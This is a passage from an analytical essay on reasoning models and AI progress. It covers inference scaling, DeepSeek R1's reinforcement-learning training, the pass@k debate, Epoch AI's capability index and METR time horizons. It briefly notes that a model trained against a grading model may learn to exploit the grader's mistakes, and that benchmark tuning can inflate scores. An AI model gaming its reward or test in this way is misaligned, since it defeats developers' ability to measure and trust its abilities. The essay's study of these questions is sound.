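Snell found that the small model generally did better on easy questions or when it was used lightly, while the larger model did better on hard questions or under heavy use. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's conversion, because he has in mind hard problems that take a person months. A commenter on the inference scaling essay, apparently the writer Gwern, objects that Snell's comparison holds the models fixed and looks at average questions, whereas in practice developers keep training new models and the hardest problems are worth the most. The commenter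 therefore considers Jones's curves a better guide, but doesn't think they favor relying on search alone. In the commenter's view, search raises the score at once and then "asymptotes hard", after which only a better model can improve the search. The commenter adds that if search alone were enough, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s.

The size of the predicted jump depends on how long extra inference compute keeps helping and on its exchange rate with training compute. If inference compute stopped helping after two of the four orders of magnitude, the gain would equal 1.7 orders of magnitude of training compute instead of 3.3. If the exchange rate for some task were 2 instead of 1.2, the gain would equal two orders. Three orders of magnitude is a reasonable guess for mathematics or programming, where answers are easy to check, but a poor one for mental work as a whole.

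### Where more thinking stops helping

Models often stop improving because they have no new answers to try, rather than because they run out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. In one version of the experiment, they also told the model whether each answer was right. Even then, among the runs that never found the right answer, 86% on FrontierMath, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro ended because of repeated answers. This feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with it and 9.3 without it.

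Starting over can get a model past such a block. Splitting the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt was right, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it added only about three points, because each attempt needs many tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from separate attempts than older ones did, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models seem to be better at changing their approach within a single attempt.

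Longer thinking can also lower a score, which researchers call inverse scaling. McFadyen and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 in which longer runs hurt performance. On questions about nested beliefs, OpenAI's o3 did worse at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, although a cap on its output may explain part of the drop. Some of these cases are consistent with Premise 4, because people also talk themselves out of right answers. The cases are harder to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's table, in which every row is better than the one above it.

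It can be hard to tell a limit of the model from a limit of the test. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles and failed completely on large ones. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of failure, though they had room for more. Critics replied that the models could not fit the longest solutions into their output limits and that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

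A sudden collapse is also likely in the Tower of Hanoi, because a small error rate compounds over many moves, as it did in the 20-step tasks. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one illegal move spoils the solution. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, would finish 8 discs (255 moves) 77% of the time, 10 discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and 12 discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. Compounding errors don't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder. That decline suggests that they had not learned to match their effort to the task. But the collapse alone is no better evidence that the models lack a kind of thinking than a sudden rise would be that they had gained one.

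### Whether an older model previews the next

The exchange rate also matters for the argument that progress will be smoother because giving a current model more inference compute previews what the next model can do. Brown calls inference compute "a window into the future" and suggests that society would have time to prepare, since an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

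The preview takes more compute than it first appears, because at Jones's exchange rate, matching a model with 100 times the training compute takes 15 × 15 = 225 times the inference compute. Brown's example also depends on prices falling 10,000-fold in a year. At the tenfold yearly fall estimated in the essay on inference scaling, the same drop would take four years, so the preview would come earlier but fewer people could afford it.

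A more basic objection is that the older model may level off before it reaches the newer one's abilities. Someone who has failed to solve a problem in 20 years is unlikely to solve it in 40, even if a more gifted person could do it in a month. Defenders of the argument reply that the increase from 20 years to 40 is very small on a logarithmic scale, and that nobody has watched a person think about one problem for a thousand years.

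The British measurements give some support to both sides. The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, allows up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, levelled off at what looks like a floor, while its Mythos Preview, from April 2026, completed most of the steps. No tested budget would have let Sonnet 4.5 preview Mythos. The three models in between were still improving when their tokens ran out. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, and later ones generally kept improving. Newer models also solved more tasks that older ones could not solve reliably at any budget, and on several benchmarks those tasks were the harder ones. An older model with a larger budget therefore seems to preview only models a short way ahead, perhaps one generation.

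The preview also depends on people running models with enough inference compute. Brown points out that companies typically test for dangerous abilities with less than $100 of inference compute, while a government could spend $10 million. Very long tasks also take time to test, since the only sure way to learn what a model will do after a month of work is to let it work for a month.

The argument also doesn't put an upper limit on progress, because the curves show only what developers can expect from methods they already have. If someone finds a design that gets the same results with a hundredth of the compute, models could move two orders of magnitude along the curve at once, and tests of the old design would not have revealed this in advance.

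The comment attributed to Gwern suggests that an expensive reasoning model may be most useful for producing training data for its successor. When the model finds a right answer after a long search, its developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remains, as DeepMind did when it trained AlphaGo Zero's network to imitate its own search. A company that trains models this way has little reason to sell the expensive intermediate ones. Its researchers would see abilities rise step by step, but outsiders would see only the released models, so the size of each jump they saw would depend partly on how long the company waited between releases.

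## What training models to reason added

Extra attempts and longer runs improve a finished model's results. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 also went through extra training, and people explain its effect in three ways. If the training gave them a new faculty, they should have improved at once on every task people do by thinking slowly, as premises 4 and 5 imply. If it taught them to use a faculty they already had, the gains should have come quickly but stopped at problems the earlier model could sometimes solve. If it was more practice on tasks that a program can mark, the gains should appear on all such tasks and continue as long as developers find new ones.

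### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek described its training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The team first built a model called R1-Zero. They started from a base model, one trained only to predict text, and gave it no examples of good reasoning. Each training step went as follows.

1. The program picks 32 questions with answers that it can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises.
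2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. A template tells it to reason first and answer afterwards, but not how to reason.
3. Fixed rules score each attempt. In mathematics they compare the final answer with the right one, and in programming they run the code on test cases. Following the template also earns credit.
4. The program compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.
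5. It adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable, with limits on how far one step can change the model.

The comparison in step 4 gives attempt *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, the value

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

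DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length. It also began to write "wait" much more often and to go back over its work, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". Scores and lengths jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. The jump is therefore better evidence that the old limit had constrained the model than that the model had suddenly learned to reason.

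### Whether the ability was already there

If the base model could already solve the problems occasionally, training may only have made it solve them more often. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training might raise its success rate to 90% on seven and lower it to zero on the other three.

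| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school word problems it solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. They conclude that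 training made good reasoning more frequent but added no new kind. By contrast, small models that had learned from R1's chains of thought beat their base model at every number of attempts, so a stronger teacher can add something new.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that pass@256 tends to fall under ordinary training even when a model learns to solve new problems. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method above.) If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of at least one success in 256 is about 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's attempts more alike and so reduce its successes on other problems. In one run, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 on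 two tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A model trained with DeepSeek's formula would have learned nothing from such problems, but the formula Chen and colleagues used penalises every wrong attempt, which pushes the model towards things it hasn't tried. Their own method, which concentrates on these problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30.

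Forgetting may explain why researchers disagree. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a small model on easy problems, hard problems or both. Only training on the hard problems raised its pass@128 on a set of olympiad questions, from 68.8% to 69.9%. With four times as much of this training, overall pass@k fell because the model forgot how to do some easier problems, but it kept improving on problems the base model couldn't solve. In an unfamiliar subject the model has little to forget, which would explain why some longer training runs have produced clear gains in what a model can solve.

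*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports one such experiment, in which long periods of almost no success on a family of programming tasks were followed by an abrupt rise. This is the closest result in the dispute to the jump in premise 5. However, the score counts only full passes, which can make steady progress look sudden, and each rise was on one family of tasks. Two other results also count against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by combining existing ones, and pass@k improved at every model size. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that a commercial coding model's average attempt and its best of several both improved throughout training. Yue and colleagues had suggested that larger runs, in which a model acts over many turns, might go beyond the base model.

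### Reasoning from base models without training

Some researchers have tried to get the same results without changing the model's parameters. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du raise the probability of each complete answer to a power, then rescale so the probabilities add up to 1. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, raising them to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. There are too many possible answers to list, so the program approximates this by repeatedly rewriting parts of a draft. They report that this made a base model's single answers about as good as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better.

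Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, got 75.8% on a set of 500 competition problems with a faster version of Karan and Du's method. Chen and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.5% with ordinary sampling and 77.5% after reinforcement learning, though the scoring rules may have differed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), however, the method added only 2.4 to 3.5 points on those 500 problems, and the trained models stayed about 5 to 14 points ahead across the tests. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that the method beat a simpler way of favouring probable tokens only when the base model already suited the task.

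*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) separates how to carry out reasoning behaviours from when to use them. In its hybrid system, a base model writes the text, and a signal from a reasoning model determines when to trigger each behaviour by adding vectors to the base model's internal state. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the reasoning model, training must mainly have taught the model when to use each behaviour. But the researchers chose the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next tokens, so some of the ability to carry out the behaviours may also have come from the reasoning model.

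Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the change is modest. Nguyen and colleagues found that a straight-line approximation around the base model reproduced almost all the effects of reinforcement learning, but failed badly for models trained to imitate written solutions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which outputs a model produces but barely changes its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

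In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues said the question was still under debate. The results so far suggest that ordinary training mostly makes existing skills more reliable, and that training aimed at hard problems also adds some new skills, which let the model solve problems the base model failed hundreds of times. Most public experiments use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they may underestimate what the largest developers can do.

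Whether training seems to add a new ability or improve an old one also depends on the length of the task. The model in the earlier example, which got each step right with probability 0.80, finished about 1% of its 20-step tasks. It will probably succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so by the pass@256 measure it already has the ability. On a 100-step task it succeeds about once in five billion attempts, while a model that training has raised to 0.98 per step succeeds 13% of the time, so the same gain in reliability looks like a new ability. A forecaster who accepts that training only draws out existing skills can therefore still expect models to complete tasks that they could not have completed before in any practical number of attempts.

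### What the training was worth

Epoch AI has estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning, meaning how many times more ordinary training compute would have brought the same improvement. Its researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and benchmark scores of several OpenAI models. They used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, the model they assumed o1 was built on. The gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across this test and two mathematics tests, the gain for early reasoning models was roughly tenfold, although the extra training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

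Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and estimated a gain of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about ten. Claude 3.7 can run with or without extended thinking, so its results can help separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because such gains multiply, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2 in a tenfold gain.

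Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit, some may have seen the test questions in training, and Claude 3.7 may differ from Claude 3.5 in more than its reasoning training. The curves also don't account for other improvements in training methods, which could make the gain from reasoning look too small. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores on the 2024 AIME of 39.2% for V3 and 79.8% for R1, but this comparison can't be used to check the estimates because V3 had learned partly from an earlier version of R1.

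A factor of ten is large but not unique. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading companies often find improvements worth 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10. Josephson puts the transformer at 10 to 50 times, which casts doubt on Epoch AI's view that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance, at least on its benchmarks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the transformer was worth about 8 times the compute in small models and 77 times at the scale of 2017's larger ones. The value of reasoning may also depend on scale, so a figure measured on GPT-4o doesn't necessarily apply to later models.

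On Aschenbrenner's trend, a tenfold gain is about one year of progress, and he had guessed that going from hundreds of tokens to millions would add three years' worth. The early reasoning models made only part of that increase. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, and extended thinking multiplied this by another 10 to 20, for a total increase of 20 to 60 times. By the ratio Jones measured in the board game Hex, that would be equivalent to about 12 to 30 times the training compute. This is slightly above Epoch AI's central estimate and well within its range, so the Hex ratio was a reasonable guide on these benchmarks.

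### Longer thinking and its cost

Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), attributes more of the improvement to longer thinking. Epoch AI had attributed the whole difference between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 with extended thinking off to training, but Claude 3.7 wrote more tokens even in that mode. When Ord compares the two at the same number of tokens, Claude 3.5 is only slightly worse. Most of the improvement required longer chains of thought, about 30 times as long in Ord's example. Training added perhaps 1% to the cost of building the model, but each answer of that length costs 30 times as much.

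Ord also compares the returns from the two kinds of compute, using graphs from OpenAI. A hundred times as much thinking raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match 100 times as much thinking. At first, even large increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute. If a developer uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the original training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the original training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A forecaster who extrapolated the early gains would therefore have wrongly assumed that later increases would add as little to the total.

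Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both how long the cost lasts and how poor the returns are. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold each year, so a 30-fold increase would disappear in one and a half to two years. Ord's estimate of the returns comes from a few points on graphs, and OpenAI has probably found more efficient training methods since. The reply also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of thinking, including many of METR's, though it agrees with Ord that those tasks usually need long outputs. The example of the 100-step task shows how both points can be true. A model may need thousands of tokens to finish such a task, but extra tokens are of little use until each step is reliable enough.

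### Whether ease of checking decides where gains appear

DeepSeek's method needs a score for every attempt, so it works best where scoring is easy and hard to cheat. This could explain the pattern of gains without appealing to slow thinking. DeepSeek published results for several stages of R1's development, so two rounds of reinforcement learning can be compared. The first round concentrated on reasoning tasks. The second also rewarded helpful answers to general requests, with scores from a separate model trained to predict which answers people would prefer.

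| Test | First round, before and after | Second round, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0, 74.0 | 78.1, 79.8 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 57.5, 63.5 | 64.6, 65.9 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval) | 50.1, 55.8 | 62.1, 87.6 |

In each round, the model improved most on the kind of task that round newly rewarded. The last row partly measures style, since a judge picks the response it prefers, but it shows that the same model made its largest gains on different tasks as the rewards changed.

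Software engineering is a better test, because it is slow work for people and a program can check the results. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek report that R1 showed no great improvement over V3 on these tasks. They explain that they did little reinforcement learning on them because each attempt took so long to check. If training had given R1 a general ability to think slowly, that ability should have helped with software anyway.

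Writing is even harder to mark, because no fixed rule separates good stories from bad ones. A second model can mark the attempts, but the model in training may learn to exploit the marker's mistakes instead of writing better. DeepSeek therefore used rewards from such markers only in the last few hundred steps. If human experts spent one hour marking each of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training, the work would take more than 2,600 working years.

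Ease of checking only partly explains where reasoning helps. Chain-of-thought prompting brought large gains in 2022 without any training on marked attempts. A program can instantly mark a guess about where a photograph was taken, yet reasoning barely helped with that task. Easy checking lets developers train a model on a task, but for the model to improve, they have to actually do the training, some of its attempts have to succeed, and extra steps have to help.

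Developers can also make more tasks checkable. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI developed general techniques for hard-to-check work while preparing for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where every step of a proof must be sound. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training on material that no program can grade, by rewarding reasoning that makes a known good answer more probable. One version uses the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a single badly predicted token lowers the reward sharply. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43.

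A forecaster who accepts this explanation would expect AI to improve sooner at tasks where attempts are easier to check. Mathematics with numerical answers and short programs would come first, then large software projects as they become easier to test, and later work that only an expert can judge or whose quality becomes clear only with time. People need slow thought for all of these tasks, so the fast and slow split gives no reason to expect AI to improve at them in that order, or even at different times.

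## Whether reasoning models broke the trend

If the argument is right, AI capabilities should have jumped when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and perhaps improved faster afterwards. Testing this requires results from the best models over several years, on measures that cover many tasks.

The main record of this kind is the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method behind it, partly as a way to detect rapid accelerations. The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, so that

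expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates what the points mean with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. Going from 140 to 145 raises a model's expected score from 39% to 49% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 25% to 48% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* adds that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index began.

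### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure over time.

| Curve | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant progress |
| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | A level shift, a slope change or both |
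| A straight line, with a single break if the data favour one | A change at a date that the data pick out |
| a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration at a rate set by p |
| a + be^(ct) | Exponential growth |
| a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that becomes infinite at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, they started with models released up to June 2024, fitted each curve, and predicted the scores of later models. Then they added one more model and repeated the process. They mainly compared the curves by their average error over the following six months. They reached the same broad conclusions with four ways of preparing the data, one of which drew straight lines between successive record-holders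 so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started above the other models' line and improved two to three times as fast. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure. Those curves have no jump, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that it jumped. The two-line fit also used information that the other curves didn't, about which of the later models were reasoning models.

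A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. The WeirdML results also go back only about a year before the reasoning models, so a real break could have been missed.

The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the acceleration may be weaker in other kinds of work. The pattern fits the explanation that gains appear where developers can score a model's attempts automatically. A general ability to think slowly should have helped on WeirdML too.

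### The size of the jump

Epoch AI redrew the two ECI lines in September 2026. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6.4 points a year and stood at about 132.6 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The line for reasoning models starts that day at 137.3. The level shift is therefore

(137.3 − 132.6) / 6.4 = 4.7 / 6.4 ≈ 0.73 years,

or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. That is far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity, and about a quarter of the three years of progress that Aschenbrenner expected from longer thinking. It is close to the tenfold compute-equivalent gain that Epoch AI estimated for early reasoning models, which is worth about a year on Aschenbrenner's trend.

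Measured by individual models, the jump was similar in September but larger by December. The record before September was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, set 12 weeks earlier. o1-mini scored 136.6, which by AI Impacts' formula put it 6.6 / 6.4 − 0.2, or about 0.8 years, ahead of the trend. In December the full o1 scored 142.7, which was 8.4 points above the non-reasoning line, or about 16 months of progress. Counting o1 rather than o1-mini as the first reasoning model therefore makes the jump about 1.6 times as large.

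These two releases each raised the top score by more than six points, while none of the next 11 record-holders, up to June 2026, raised it by more than 3.2. This looks like a level shift spread over three months.

The table below compares reasoning models with similar models from the same developer, using the same September data. The last column converts the difference in score into time, at 6.4 points a year.

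| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference | Months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview, 135.8 | 6.7 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 136.2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025), 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025), 144.8 | 5.7 | 11 |

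Three of the four pairs differ by about a year of progress. The comparisons are imperfect because developers may have changed other things between versions, and V3 had already learned from an early version of R1. Still, they support the estimate from the trend lines without depending on where those lines are drawn.

All these figures are uncertain. For each trend line, Epoch AI gives a range that should contain the next record-holder's score 90% of the time. On 12 September 2024, that range was 133.3 to 140.6 for reasoning models and about 127.3 to 137.7 for non-reasoning models. o1-mini's score of 136.6 lies within both, so one unusually good non-reasoning model could have matched it. Only o1's score, three months later, was clearly outside the non-reasoning range.

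### What the steeper slope adds

Reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year, compared with 6.4 for the models before them, so their lead over the old trend has grown.

| Time since September 2024 | Lead over the old line | In years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 points | 0.7 |
| One year | 12.5 points | 2.0 |
| Two years | 20.3 points | 3.2 |

After two years, more than three quarters of the lead comes from the change of slope. The level shift added less than one extra year of progress, and the faster pace added about 2.4 more years. Premise 5, that slow thinking arrives nearly all at once, implies that most of the gain should have come at the start. The record better fits a modest first step followed by a long period in which developers improved the new models.

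The lead after two years depends on how much non-reasoning models would have improved, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's line for them ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, because the classification counts every later model as a reasoning model, including some that answer without long reasoning, such as GPT-4.1. The old line therefore has to be extrapolated 18 months beyond its data to reach September 2026. If developers had never found a way to train models to reason, they would have spent the money on something else, which might have made the old line steeper.

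Even the trend before reasoning models depends on where the record starts. Epoch AI starts it with GPT-4, which was an outlier when it came out and led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by only 0.3 points. A straight line through the nine non-reasoning record-holders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5 rises by about 11 points a year. Against that trend, reasoning models improved only 1.3 times as fast, and their initial lead equaled about five months of progress.

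Starting with Claude 3 Opus is just as selective, since it leaves out the year in which the record hardly moved. A separate Epoch AI analysis includes older models, going back to December 2021, and found an earlier slope of 8.3 points a year. METR's time horizons imply a similar figure. They historically doubled about every 210 days, which comes to 8.7 points a year at five points per doubling. At 8.3 points a year, the initial lead of 4.7 points equals about seven months of progress, and reasoning models have improved about 1.7 times as fast as their predecessors.

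### When the acceleration began

The timing of the acceleration seems to rule out reasoning models as its cause. Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 bend dates it tried, the best fit was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at the bend.

These estimates are very uncertain. When the researchers repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, 90% of the estimated dates for the bend fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and even the end of that range comes before the first reasoning model. The later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one. A bent line fit better than a straight one in 90% of resamples by one standard criterion and in about 80% by a stricter one.

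The method explains much of this, because it requires the two parts of the line to meet at the bend and so can't represent a jump. If the record did jump in September 2024, the line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the higher level in time. Of the two lines from September 2026, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the other and rises 7.8 points a year faster. If we extend it backwards, it crosses the other 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years before 12 September 2024, in early February. A jump in September followed by faster progress could therefore look like a bend in the first half of 2024. Resampling doesn't correct for this, because the requirement applies to every resample.

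Still, the early date can't be entirely dismissed, because non-reasoning models were improving quickly in 2024. Their best ECI score rose from 126.5 in February to 134.3 in October, when Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Something other than long chains of thought must have caused those gains. The ECI record is consistent with non-reasoning models improving faster during 2024 and reasoning models then adding both a jump and a further increase in pace.

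### METR's time horizons

The change appears later in METR's time-horizon data. Epoch AI dated the acceleration to October 2024, with progress about 40% faster afterwards. That date fits the arrival of reasoning models better, but the individual results show no clear jump.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes |
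| o1-preview (reasoning) | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
| o1 (reasoning) | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 (reasoning) | April 2025 | 91 minutes |
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | November 2025 | 289 minutes |

The first reasoning model barely beat a non-reasoning model from three months before, and another non-reasoning model overtook it six weeks later. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order of these three models, released between June and October 2024, could be wrong. Even so, if a new kind of thinking had immediately transformed performance on long tasks, the gain should have been easier to see. METR's tasks are mostly software work that takes many steps, which slow thinking ought to help with.

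The pace did increase. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt added that developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's without producing any very large jumps. From o1-preview to Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 13-fold in 438 days, or one doubling every 118 days. The ECI implies a similar rate of one doubling about every 130 days, based on 14 points a year and five points per doubling.

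More recent doubling times are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Those estimates imply a doubling in about two months, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true improvement could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly four doublings. Cotra explains that the test has few very long tasks, that METR often has to guess how long people would take to do them, and that the best models now complete nearly all the tasks in the test. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned on METR's behalf that these abilities were becoming harder to measure. The doubling time of about four months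 is therefore the latest estimate based on reasonably precise measurements.

### What else changed

The division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also less clear than two lines on a graph suggest. Epoch AI notes that within a few months developers began using much more inference compute, added more reinforcement learning to training, and released models that write out reasoning. Because these changes nearly always came together, the trend can't show how much each contributed.

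The argument from fast and slow thinking depends partly on which of the three caused most of the acceleration. If it was the written reasoning, the acceleration supports premise 4, that a chain of thought gives a model slow thinking. If it was reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, developers might have gotten much of the same acceleration from models that answer more briefly. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result on METR's tasks somewhat supports the second possibility, but that is only one model, and Anthropic may have improved it in other ways.

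Spending on hardware is another possible cause. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Progress sped up as this growth slowed, but companies need time to install chips, train models on them and release the results, so some of the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 may have come from the surge of 2023.

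Competition also made the steps in the record smaller. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader on the ECI after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, with each leader staying on top for a median of about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about two points. When one company led for a year, its next model could be a large step up, but several companies releasing models in turn split the same progress into small steps. Epoch AI's interpolated data account for this in measurements of the pace, but frequent releases still make a jump in any one model harder to recognise.

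Part of the acceleration may also come from the benchmarks. The ECI relies partly on scores that developers report, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. If developers now train on material closer to the benchmarks than before, the index will rise faster than ability in general. Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, but this only guards against selective reporting.

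### The record up to November 2026

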